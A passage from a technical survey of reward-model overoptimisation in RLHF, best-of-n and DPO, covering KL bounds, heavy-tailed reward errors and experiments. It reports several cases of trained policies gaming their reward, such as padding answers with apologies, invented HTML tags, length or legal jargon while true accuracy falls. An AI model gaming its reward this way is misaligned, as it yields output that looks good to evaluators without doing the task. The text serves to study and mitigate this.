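where K is the KL and ρ = σ/√(σ² + τ²) is the correlation between proxy and gold reward. This is the curve for a correct reward multiplied by ρ. If noise and quality have equal variances, best-of-16 raises the proxy reward by 2.50σ and the gold reward by 1.25σ, compared with 1.77σ for a perfect proxy. The curve is lower at every KL but has no peak.

Correlated noise doesn't make gold reward peak and then fall either, as long as the proxy and gold rewards are jointly normal. The average gold reward is still a linear function of the proxy score, so it either rises throughout or falls from the start. Gao and colleagues also proved an approximate version of this result for small bounded noise. They concluded that the falls they measured need another explanation, or noise with a different distribution (such as heavy-tailed errors, discussed later).

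The condition for a peak is easiest to see from a derivative. If the policy is the initial one tilted by exp(t · proxy), then

d/dt E[gold] = Cov(gold, proxy),

with the covariance taken over the *current* policy's responses. The gold reward rises for as long as the two rewards are positively correlated among the responses the policy now produces, and it peaks when their covariance reaches zero. Tilting a joint normal distribution shifts its means and leaves its covariances alone, so under Gaussian noise the covariance stays at σ² and that point never arrives. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* derives the same zero-covariance condition for *soft best-of-n*, which draws n responses and picks one at random, favouring those with high scores. A reward model's validation accuracy, by contrast, usually describes responses from the initial policy.

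### Errors on unfamiliar responses can reverse it

The covariance can change sign only if the relationship between the proxy and gold rewards changes as the policy moves, which is known as *extremal* Goodhart. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better because that was true in its training data, and keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mechanism, in which strong optimisation pushes the policy towards responses that were rare in the proxy's training data, and superficial features dominate the scores of those responses.

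Very few bad responses are enough to make held-out reward peak and then fall. Suppose the proxy is exactly right about 999 responses in every 1,000, and their rewards are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The remaining one is an exploit, with a true reward of −5 and a proxy score above all the others. Best-of-n returns an exploit whenever it draws at least one.

| n | KL (nats) | Chance of returning an exploit | True reward with a perfect proxy | True reward with this proxy |
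|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.4% | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.6% | 1.77 | 1.66 |
| 50 | 2.93 | 4.9% | 2.25 | 1.90 |
| 200 | 4.30 | 18% | 2.75 | 1.34 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 63% | 3.24 | −1.97 |

The true reward peaks near n = 50 and falls far below its starting value by n = 1,000. Yet only about 0.2% of random pairs contain an exploit, so the proxy's validation accuracy would look almost perfect. If exploits were one in a million, a set of 90,000 comparisons would probably contain none.

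Real exploits can be just as simple. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a policy that exploited a reward model which had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on school mathematics problems. The reward was a score from 1 to 5 from a larger model that was given the correct answer. The score rose sharply while accuracy on test problems peaked early and then fell, and the answers filled up with superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags.

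Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) provide more direct evidence that proxies get worse as the policy moves. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, they trained five reward models on identical data with different random seeds, and optimised a policy against the models' average score. The variance between the five scores nearly tripled during optimisation, because the policy moved away from the familiar responses on which the models gave similar scores.

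Gao and colleagues attribute the α term mainly to regressional effects and the β term mainly to extremal ones. This fits the Gaussian calculation, in which noise lowers the slope in d and adds no second term, but it is still only an interpretation of a fitted curve. A bounded reward also bends the curve below a straight line in d, even when the proxy is perfect, so diminishing returns may explain some of β, though they can't explain the fall in reward.

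Their taxonomy has two more categories. In *causal* Goodhart, a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it, so optimising the feature doesn't improve quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a case in which a changed prompt raised a model's score for matching reference explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model mimicked the wording of the references but got no better at identifying defects. In *adversarial* Goodhart, the policy manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their scaling laws might break down for stronger ones.

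### Does a KL penalty do more than early stopping?

In Gao and colleagues' runs, the KL penalty acted like early stopping. At a given KL, it raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that the higher proxy reward means the penalty led to a different policy.

This result counts against the usual justification for the penalty, but it comes from a single setup with mostly default PPO settings, and Gao and colleagues warned that other settings might change it. PPO also limits how much the policy changes at each step, which slows the growth of KL even without an explicit penalty. Gao and colleagues did not know why this limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty.

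Coste and colleagues' results are compatible with the penalty acting as early stopping. They repeated the experiment with open models, mislabelling 25% of the comparisons to imitate disagreement between human labellers. With a single reward model, a KL penalty of 0.2 was enough to prevent the gold reward from falling, but its final value was considerably lower, as one would expect if the penalty stopped the policy well short of the peak.

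Ackermann and colleagues provide the main evidence on the other side. They trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes to follow instructions and stopped every run early, based on its win rate during training. If a penalty were only a form of early stopping, it should have added little. These are the win rates against reference responses, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge:

| Parameters | Before reinforcement learning | No penalty | KL penalty |
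|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |

The penalty helped at every size. But the comparison was not at equal KL, and the penalised runs had an extra setting to tune, which gave them more chances to do well. The judge also supplied the preferences for the reward model, so it was not fully independent.

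A second experiment by the same team did compare policies at equal KL. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model as the judge, and periodically reset the reference in the KL penalty to the current policy. At the same KL from the initial policy, runs with resets achieved a higher gold reward than runs with a fixed reference, whatever the penalty coefficient. In theory, resets should give no advantage at equal KL. If training reaches the exact optimum with coefficient β before each of i resets, the resulting policy is the same exponential tilt that a fixed reference would give with coefficient β/i. The advantage must therefore come from the path that training takes.

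Ackermann and colleagues think that long training between resets leads to flatter optima, where small changes to the model hardly affect the reward. They argue that proxies are more accurate there. Consistent with this, they found that the proxy's error on the policy's own responses and the size of the gradient fell together between resets. Their proof assumes continuous actions and a Gaussian policy, which language models don't have.

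Gao and colleagues' finding thus seems specific to one way of training. A fixed penalty may have little effect beyond that of early stopping, but the gold reward a policy can reach at a given KL also depends on how it is trained.

### The same hump without a separate reward model

Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found the same peak and fall in DPO and related methods, even though these fit the policy directly to comparisons and so have no separate proxy for the policy to exploit. They compared DPO with IPO, which fits a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected responses, and SLiC, which stops increasing the margin once it is large enough. The policies were Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with those in the dataset.

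Win rates rose and then fell as the KL grew. With loose KL constraints, most runs of the largest model did best after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest model started to decline almost immediately. With IPO, the largest model showed little or no decline. Similar curves for a Gemma 2 model on a dialogue dataset suggest that this pattern is not limited to Pythia or to summaries. Each configuration had only one run.

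Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. Their best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d (the square root of the KL), fitted about as well. The data therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls as d grows, but they aren't enough to choose between the two formulas.

DPO has no separate reward model, so the explanation is somewhat different. A DPO policy defines an implicit reward for each response, proportional to the log of its density ratio to the initial policy, and the loss depends only on the difference in this reward between the two responses in each pair. Suppose there are three responses and two contradictory comparisons, one preferring A to B and the other B to A, and the initial policy gives A and B equal probability. The loss is then lowest whenever the new policy also gives A and B equal probability,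 whether that is a half each or almost nothing. If it is almost nothing, nearly all the probability goes to C, which no labeller has seen.

In a small artificial task, Rafailov and colleagues confirmed that DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability onto sequences absent from the data. For DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of the implicit reward had little or no correlation with the win rate. For IPO the correlation was weak, and it arose only because larger models did better on both. A developer who watches only the training loss or the preference accuracy could therefore miss the decline.

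Excessive length accounts for part of the fall in held-out reward. Smaller models and models with tighter KL budgets relied more on length. Correcting for length changed the curve, but held-out reward still peaked and then fell, so the policies must also have been exploiting other features.

### Replications, and cases where no fall appears

Other teams have reproduced this rise and fall with different models and tasks. Coste and colleagues found it with Pythia policies and a gold model trained on human preferences. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found it with PPO on OPT models, using a proxy with 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model with 6.7 billion. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n on school mathematics problems rose and then fell as n grew.

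*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained on legal reasoning with GRPO, whose accuracy began to fall almost at once. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions was 43 points lower than before training, and the answers were longer, with more citations and legal jargon. The logged KL at step 45 was only 0.007. GRPO code usually averages KL over tokens. If this run did too, the KL over a 300-token answer would be about 2 nats, which is still small by the standards of PPO runs.

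Most of these experiments use a gold model as the judge, and gold models also make errors. The 8-billion-parameter gold model in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) matched 75.2% of the preference labels in its validation set. The policies are also small by 2026 standards. The largest that Gao, Coste, Rafailov, Ackermann and their colleagues trained had 6.9 billion parameters.

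A proxy can be wrong without making held-out reward fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives the simplest example, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. It ranks every response correctly, so best-of-n selects the same responses as it would with the true reward. The same holds for any proxy that is an increasing function of the true reward. The effect of a proxy's errors depends on whether they favour the responses that optimisation selects.

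*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* calls the rise and fall of true reward an inevitable property of best-of-n and similar methods, but its theorem is weaker. Under the theorem, the true reward changes direction at most once as n grows, so it could rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, which is still too general. For example, if u is a response's proxy percentile and its true reward is 1 + cos(ln(−ln u)), the average under best-of-n is 1 + 0.52 cos(ln n + c) for some constant c, which keeps rising and falling as n grows. The theorem does hold when the average true reward, as a function of the proxy percentile, changes direction at most once. This condition covers a proxy that is reliable up to some score and misleading above it.

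Aminian and colleagues find a similar pattern in an upper bound on the gain from soft best-of-n. As selection becomes more aggressive, the bound keeps growing if the reward is exact, but peaks at an intermediate setting if the reward is imperfect. This agrees with the experiments, although a peak in the upper bound doesn't prove that the true reward peaks.

More cautious scoring can also remove the fall, at least within the range tested. Coste and colleagues scored each response by the lowest of their five reward models, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Under best-of-n, held-out reward didn't fall with either rule up to n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats, even with a quarter of the labels wrong. It did fall with the plain average when labels were noisy. Under PPO, the cautious rules reduced the fall, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance.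 Taking the lowest score works only if at least one model doesn't overrate the response, so it doesn't protect against an error that all five share. *From Curiosity to Caution* reports that performance improves steadily with n under another pessimistic rule, and *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) presents a regularised version of best-of-n whose performance does not fall as n grows.

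Replacing the judge with a fixed rule helps too. Ackermann and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the school mathematics problems. When a program checked the answers, the model reached 72.9% accuracy without a KL penalty, and adding one made almost no difference. When a language model judged the answers, accuracy started at 37.5% and ended at 1.9% without a penalty and 55.5% with one.

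Held-out accuracy can still fall under a rule-based reward. On harder mathematics problems, the same team's unregularised model kept improving on the easiest fifth of the questions after step 250, while its accuracy on most of the harder ones fell by one or two points. The team calls this a form of reward hacking. But the program's grading was not the problem, so the likelier cause is how training was divided between easy and hard questions. A fall in held-out accuracy therefore does not by itself show that the reward model was wrong.

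## How much KL a given amount of preference data can support

However well a proxy uses its training data, those data limit how much true reward anyone can gain by optimising it. Aouad and colleagues worked out how this limit combines with the KL budget. In their model, M comparisons and a budget of K nats can support a gain in true reward that grows in proportion to

√min(log M, K).

At small K, the KL budget limits the gain, which follows the square-root law for a correct reward. At large K, the policy has already used all the information in the comparisons, so more KL adds no further gain.

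### The selection model

The model reduces fine-tuning to picking one response from a list. Each response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Labellers compare up to M pairs of responses. In one version they always choose the response with the higher true reward, and in the other their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and are sometimes wrong.

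A policy can choose only *admissible* responses. Each response is admissible with probability p, independently of its reward and of the comparisons. A low p describes a dataset in which few of the compared responses are usable for the prompt. The initial policy is *reward-blind*, meaning its choice may depend on which responses are admissible and which pairs the labellers compared, but not on the labels or the rewards. The new policy can also use the labels. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) analyse a related selection model in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*.

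### Both halves of the upper bound

The reward is normally distributed with mean μ, whichever response a reward-blind policy produces. The entropy inequality used earlier for correct rewards therefore still applies, so the gain is at most σ√(2K) for any number of comparisons.

The other half of the proof counts responses and doesn't use KL. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. Rewards are independent, so the labels carry no information about any other response, and its expected reward is still μ. Only admissible responses that appear in a comparison can contribute to the gain. Even a policy with access to their exact rewards could gain no more than the average of Z, where Z is the largest value of R − μ among them, or zero if all of these values are negative.

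To bound that average, take any t > 0. The quantity exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t(R − μ)) over these responses, and there are at most 2pM of them on average, so

E[exp(tZ)] ≤ 1 + 2pM exp(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) exp(t²σ²/2).

The exponential function is convex, so exp(t E[Z]) is no larger than the left-hand side. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

E[Z] ≤ ln(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln(1 + 2pM))/σ, which gives E[Z] ≤ σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). Together, the two halves give

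gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

M comparisons limit the gain exactly as much as a KL budget of ln(1 + 2pM) nats would. The proof covers both exact and noisy labels and assumes only that rewards are sub-Gaussian.

The bound assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent. Suppose instead that reward depends only on length, and we don't know whether longer answers are better or worse. A single exact comparison between a long answer and a short one tells us which, and after that only the KL budget limits the gain. Real reward models also generalise from the responses they have seen to others, so the gain can exceed the bound.

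### A policy that matches the bound up to a constant

To show that the bound has the right order, Aouad and colleagues construct a policy that comes close to it. Let m be √(2M), rounded down. The labellers compare every pair among m chosen responses, which takes no more than M comparisons and, with exact labels, produces a full ranking. The initial policy picks uniformly among the admissible responses in this set. The new policy draws a random subset of those responses, of size s no larger than e^K, and returns the highest-ranked one. Returning the best of s responses instead of a random one costs at most ln s nats, so the policy stays within its budget. (For budgets below ln 2, it draws two responses and favours the better one slightly.)

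The gain is σ times the average maximum of s standard normal draws, which approaches σ√(2 ln s) for large s. With p = 1 and no limit on KL, the figures are:

| Comparisons | Upper bound on gain | Responses ranked | Gain of the constructed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3.8σ | 34 | 2.1σ |
| 6,000 | 4.3σ | 109 | 2.5σ |
| 60,000 | 4.8σ | 346 | 2.9σ |
| 300,000 | 5.2σ | 774 | 3.2σ |

Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the upper bound by about 37% and the constructed policy's gain by about half.

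The two columns of gains differ mainly because comparing every pair uses M comparisons to rank only about √(2M) responses, while the bound allows for 2M. If labellers could choose each pair after seeing the earlier results, a knockout tournament with 600 exact comparisons would find the best of 601 responses, for a gain of about 3.1σ. Aouad and colleagues assume a dataset fixed in advance and leave adaptive collection to future work.

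The construction also relies on an initial policy that picks only among responses the labellers compared. If those responses had 1% of the initial probability, the new policy would need 4.6 nats of KL just to put all its probability on them.

With noisy labels, the constructed policy ranks responses by the fraction of comparisons they win. Aouad and colleagues prove the same order of growth in this case, but the guarantee is weak for realistic datasets. When about a third of the labels are wrong, their bound on the reward lost to ranking errors drops below σ only at around 10³⁹ comparisons. For smaller datasets, the proof instead uses a policy based on a single comparison. The real loss may be far smaller than the bound, but experiments would have to measure it.

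### How the KL budget should grow with the data

Extra KL stops raising the upper bound at K = ln(1 + 2pM), so a sensible KL budget grows like log(pM). With p = 1, this limit is 7.1 nats for 600 comparisons and 13.3 nats for 300,000. Doubling a large dataset raises the limit by at most 0.7 nats. For the constructed policy, the useful budget is smaller, about ln(p√(2M)), which is 3.5 and 6.7 nats for the same two datasets. Raising it by 0.7 nats takes four times as much data.

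A low p makes data scarcer. If only one response in a hundred is admissible, the upper bounds fall to 2.3σ for 600 comparisons and 4.2σ for 300,000.

These budgets assume that the policy wastes no KL, so 7.1 nats is not a suitable stopping point for a PPO run. The budgets' slow growth with data is more useful as guidance, since collecting ten times as many comparisons justifies only a couple of extra nats.

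### Testing the growth law with language models

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. They took 1,000 English prompts from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, and drew responses from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Each prompt supplied 300 pairs, with no response in more than one pair. The gold model labelled the pairs, and the researchers trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the labels. They varied the dataset size by adding prompts, from 600 comparisons on two prompts to 300,000 on all 1,000.

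They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and selected among them by proxy score, using either best-of-n with n up to 8,192 or exponential tilting. For each dataset size, they recorded the highest average gold reward across the optimisation strengths they tried. Finding that peak requires the gold reward, so the results show what a developer could achieve by always stopping at the right point.

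The researchers fitted four functions of M to ten dataset sizes, each with a free intercept and slope. The table gives R², the share of the variation that each function explains, for some of their settings:

| Proxy | Labels | Selection | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | exact | best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | exact | tilting | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
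| 0.6 billion | noisy | best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | tilting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7 billion | noisy | best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | exact | tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

Growth in proportion to M or √M is clearly wrong, but choosing between √log M and log M is much harder. For the smallest proxy, the two fit almost equally well, and log M fits slightly better when the labels are noisy. For the two larger proxies with exact labels, √log M fits significantly better under both selection methods. The R² of 97% to 99% in the paper's abstract covers only the runs with exact labels. In the noisy runs, where 33.6% of the labels were wrong, R² was between 94.7% and 96.3%.

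√log M and log M are hard to tell apart over this range because √log M is almost a straight line in log M, with the best-fitting line staying within about 2% of the curve's total rise. They also diverge slowly beyond the data. Increasing M another hundredfold, to 30 million comparisons, would add 59% of the rise already measured if √log M is right and 74% if log M is right.

### How far the experiment supports the theory

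Because the intercept and slope were free, the fits test the shape of the curve but not the ceilings of 3.8σ and 5.2σ. The experiment also differs from the model more basically: if each text counts as a separate response with an independent reward, comparisons on the training prompts give no information about responses to the test prompts, and the gain should be zero. Even on the training prompts, the design would support little gain. When no response appears in two pairs, the labels show only that each winner beat one random opponent, so its expected reward is 0.56σ above average whether there are 600 pairs or 300,000.

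The measured gains must therefore come from generalisation, which the model leaves out. The same growth law may still describe how reward models generalise, and Aouad and colleagues present the selection model as an analogy. But the close fit supports an empirical regularity more than the theorem's explanation of it.

Proxies with more data also trained for longer. Each proxy trained on its comparisons once, in batches of 600, so the smallest dataset allowed one update and the largest 500. Earlier results from Gao and colleagues suggest that the amount of data matters more than the number of updates, but their threshold of about 2,000 comparisons is well above the 600 where this curve starts.

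The gold scores were not quite normal either. On the four prompts examined closely, the distributions all leaned towards low scores. The measured pattern therefore does not require a normal distribution.

No humans labelled the training pairs, and human preferences may behave differently. *WorldPM* (2025) describes preference models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, trained on about 15 million comparisons from public forums. Larger models and more data improved detection of deceptive answers, but scores on subjective preferences showed no scaling trend. Those scores measure agreement with preferences, not the reward from optimisation, so they do not contradict the √log M law, but they make it risky to assume that the law holds for subjective preferences.

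The researchers also trained no policies in the experiment and collected no new comparisons during optimisation. Gao and colleagues calculated that k rounds of optimisation, each with a proxy trained on fresh data, would add βd ln k to the final gold reward in their reinforcement learning formula. They assumed that every round has the same coefficients and that the rounds' distances add up to d.

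### A plateau without a fall

Suppose the proxy reward in the selection model is the *posterior mean*, the expected true reward given all the labels. The new policy has no other information about the rewards, so its average true reward equals its average proxy reward. Aouad and colleagues use this equality to show that optimising such a proxy achieves the gain in their theorem. The equality also implies that true reward cannot fall along the frontier, because a larger KL budget never lowers the best achievable proxy reward.

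The pairs with no shared responses are a simple example. Every winner has a posterior mean of μ + 0.56σ and every loser μ − 0.56σ. If the initial policy picks uniformly among these responses, dropping all the losers uses ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats of KL and raises expected true reward by 0.56σ. After that, the policy can only move probability between winners, and the data give no reason to prefer one winner over another. Always giving the same winner could use several more nats, but the gain in expected true reward would stay at 0.56σ.

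The proxy reward is flat over that stretch too. In the earlier experiments with peaks and falls, the proxy reward kept climbing while the held-out reward stalled or dropped, so those proxies cannot have been posterior means, even after a change of units. The held-out reward can fall along the frontier only with a *misleading proxy*, one that does not correctly account for its errors on the responses that optimisation selects.

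Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied decision-makers who pick the option with the highest estimated value. On average, that option turns out to be worth less than estimated, even when every estimate is unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example in which every option is worth zero and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of three estimates is then about 0.85 too high on average, and the highest of thirty about 2 too high. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to rank options by posterior mean, which pulls high estimates down. But if every estimate is equally noisy and the options look alike beforehand, as with the Gaussian noise discussed earlier, this lowers the winner's expected value without changing the ranking, so overestimation alone is no reason to choose a different option.

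The ranking changes when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose all responses have true rewards with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy is exact for 99% of them, but adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 to the other 1%, which are unfamiliar. The unfamiliar responses are no worse on average, but best-of-n selects them more often as n grows because their scores are more spread out. The true reward peaks at about 1.9 for n between 50 and 100, then falls to about 0.5 by n = 1,000. The posterior mean uses the same information but accounts for the noise by dividing the unfamiliar scores by 26. Best-of-1,000 then almost never selects unfamiliar responses, and the true reward rises to 3.2.

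### Measured falls and calibration

Best-of-n depends only on how the proxy ranks responses, so a proxy can be safe without being a posterior mean. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Whether or Where?* that if the average true reward never falls as proxy rank rises, then the true reward never falls as n grows. More generally, the curve of true reward against n has no more turning points than the curve of true reward against proxy rank.

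When the true reward is bounded and the proxy adds independent noise, the effect of further optimisation depends on the tails of the noise. With Gaussian noise, the true reward keeps rising towards its maximum. With Laplace noise, which has exponential tails, it levels off below the maximum without falling, because beyond some point a higher score is no better evidence of quality. With heavier tails, it eventually returns to its starting value. If the noise is largest for the worst responses, even Gaussian noise can make best-of-n worse than random selection.

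Gui and colleagues tested existing reward models on 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 responses per prompt. Performance rarely fell as n grew, and every fall occurred in code generation. But best-of-32 is only 2.5 nats from the initial policy, so the test could not have detected falls at higher KL. In a second test, they drew 256 answers to each mathematics problem. None of the four reward models produced a statistically clear fall in accuracy when it scored the question and answer together. When the researchers withheld the question, best-of-n accuracy with one model peaked at n = 4 on competition problems and was six percentage points lower at n = 256. The answers in the top 1% of that model's scores were less accurate than average, as the theorem requires.

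*From Curiosity to Caution* removed most of a fall in accuracy by correcting the reward for uncertainty, with no new preference labels. It trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical responses, then subtracted a multiple of the prediction error from the reward, because a large error marks a response as unusual. Under ordinary best-of-n, accuracy on school mathematics problems peaked at 79.3% and dropped to 71.5% at n = 512. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and ended at 81.1%. Both results used the same reward model, so the fall cannot have been due only to exhausting the information in the preference data.

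Part of the improvement, though, may come from typical answers being correct more often on these problems. Choosing the most typical response without using any reward reached 81.3%, higher than the reward model's peak. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7% with the reward model, and still fell from 18.5% to 11.0% with the penalty.

A penalty of this kind is not enough to ensure that a proxy's estimates of its own errors are always correct. Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, notes that a posterior mean protects against disappointment only if the prior is right. The selection model assumes this, because the proxy's prior is the distribution that generated the rewards, but nothing guarantees it for a real reward model. Demski suggests calibration as a partial substitute, so that estimates are not systematically too high or too low. Experience can correct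 frequent errors, but it helps little with extreme scores that have rarely occurred. *AISC team report* (2023) adds that the best-looking actions usually lie where designers have little data about true value. The further a policy moves from the responses that labellers compared, the more its true reward depends on the proxy's prior.

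## When a small KL distance limits the harm from reward errors

Developers hope to avoid misleading rewards by keeping the policy close to the initial one. How well this works depends mainly on how often the initial policy produces responses with extreme reward errors.

### How much error a KL ball admits

Write the proxy reward of a response as its true reward plus an *error*. Then for any policy, measured from the initial one,

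gain in true reward = gain in proxy reward − change in average error.

If the last term were bounded for every policy in a KL ball, a developer could trust the proxy's gains there, up to a known margin.

The entropy inequality provides such a limit when applied to the error instead of the reward. If the error is sub-Gaussian with parameter s under the initial policy, every policy within K nats satisfies

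change in average error ≤ s√(2K).

At K = 0.02 nats, the bound is 0.2s, and at K = 2 nats, it is 2s. It approaches zero as K does, and it holds regardless of how the error relates to the true reward.

The achievable gain shrinks at the same rate, so a small KL ball does not by itself guarantee an improvement. If the proxy rewards are Gaussian with standard deviation σₚ, the tilted policy gains σₚ√(2K) in proxy reward and at least (σₚ − s)√(2K) in true reward. This lower bound is positive whenever the error's scale s is smaller than σₚ. In the earlier example of independent noise, if quality and noise both have variance 1, the guaranteed true gain is 0.41√(2K) and the actual true gain is 0.71√(2K).

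The parameter s can be much larger than the standard deviation of the error. Suppose the proxy is exact except on one response in every 1,000, which it overrates by 10. The error's standard deviation is 0.32, but s is 2.7. At a KL distance of 0.5 nats, a policy can give the overrated response 13% of the time, which raises the average error by about 1.3. The square-root law for small KL, which uses the standard deviation, gives an increase of only 0.32.

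### Light and heavy tails

An error has a *light* upper tail if the probability that it exceeds t falls at least as fast as some exponential e^(−at) with a > 0, as it does for normal and exponential distributions. It has a *heavy* upper tail if that probability falls more slowly than every such exponential, as it does for Pareto, log-normal and Student-t distributions.

For any light tail, the entropy inequality gives a bound that goes to zero as K does. For example, with exponential-type tails, Mroueh's bound for rewards, applied to errors, limits the change in average error to s√(2K) + cK for some constant c. For a heavy tail, the average of exp(a · error) is infinite for every positive a, so the inequality gives no bound.

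*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the bound does not hold when errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed. In that case, a policy arbitrarily close to the initial one in KL can have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and no more true reward than the initial policy.

Suppose the initial policy's chance of producing a response with an error above t is 1/t², for t of at least 1. At t = 10,000, that is one response in 100 million. Now suppose a new policy raises that chance to 10/t, or one in 1,000, by making each of these responses 100,000 times as likely and scaling down all others slightly. Errors above t average 2t, or 20,000, so the average error rises by about 20. The logarithm of 100,000 is 11.5, so the extreme responses add 0.001 × 11.5 = 0.0115 nats to the KL divergence from the initial policy. The small reduction elsewhere subtracts 0.001, for a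 total of about 0.01 nats.

The KL distance needed falls further as t grows, because the extreme responses contribute (10/t) ln(10t) nats and the logarithm grows much more slowly than t. If the errors instead have an exponential tail, so that the chance of an error above t is e^(−t), raising that chance to 10/t also raises the average error by 10. But the logarithm of the density ratio is then about t, so the extreme responses contribute about (10/t) × t = 10 nats, even as t grows.

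| Threshold t | KL with tail 1/t² (nats) | KL with tail e^(−t) (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.082 | 9.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.011 | 9.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00015 | 10.00 |

With the exponential tail, no policy can raise the average error by 10 for less than 10 − ln 11 ≈ 7.6 nats.

Best-of-n exploits heavy tails much less efficiently because its density ratio never exceeds n. If it selected on the 1/t² errors alone, it would need about 150 samples, a KL distance of about 4 nats, to raise the average error by 20. For tails that fall like exp(−t^θ), *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* proves that the average reward under best-of-n grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ). A small n therefore cannot produce an arbitrarily large reward, even when the tail is heavy (θ < 1).

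### The four theorems

The argument of Kwa and colleagues has four parts, and only the last requires the error to be independent of the true reward.

| Theorem | Assumptions | Independence needed? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A distribution has a heavy upper tail and a finite mean | No | Another distribution has an arbitrarily high mean at an arbitrarily small KL |
| 2 | A distribution has a light tail | No | A limit on KL also limits the mean, and the change in mean vanishes with the KL |
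| 3 | The initial policy's proxy rewards have a heavy upper tail and a finite mean | No | Some policy has an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL |
| 4 | True reward and error both have light tails, true reward has no upper limit, and the proxy reward is continuous | Yes | The true reward of the KL-penalised optimum grows without limit as β goes to zero |

Theorem 3 extends Theorem 1 to language models. The new policy multiplies the initial policy's probabilities by one factor for responses whose proxy reward is above a threshold, and by another factor for all other responses. Its KL divergence from the initial policy therefore equals the KL divergence between the two policies' distributions of proxy reward.

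The main result follows from applying Theorem 2 to the true reward and Theorem 3 to the proxy. Because the true reward has a light tail, a policy at almost zero KL from the initial policy cannot get noticeably more true reward than the initial policy does, however high its proxy reward.

The same reasoning shows that a small KL protects against a large loss of true reward. If the true reward is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, its average can't change by more than σ√(2K) in either direction. At 0.01 nats that is 0.14σ, however large the reward errors are. However, a large gain in proxy reward at that KL is not evidence that the policy has improved.

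This protection disappears if the true reward has a heavy lower tail, as it might when rare responses do enormous damage. Theorem 1 then applies to the losses. In the discussion of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an earlier version of the result, one author agreed that the average true reward "could be anything" when both utility and error are heavy-tailed.

### Where independence matters

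The tilting factor exp(proxy reward/β) equals exp(true reward/β) times exp(error/β). If the error is independent of the true reward, the second factor averages to the same constant at every level of true reward. The true rewards then have the same distribution that a perfect proxy would give at the same β, and the error only adds KL. This is why Theorem 4 holds. The theorem's formal statement omits independence, but Kwa and colleagues list it as a requirement in their discussion.

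The theorem also requires tails that fall faster than every exponential. If the error is exponentially distributed with mean 1, each further unit of average error adds about one nat of KL divergence, so the penalised objective has no maximum when β is below 1.

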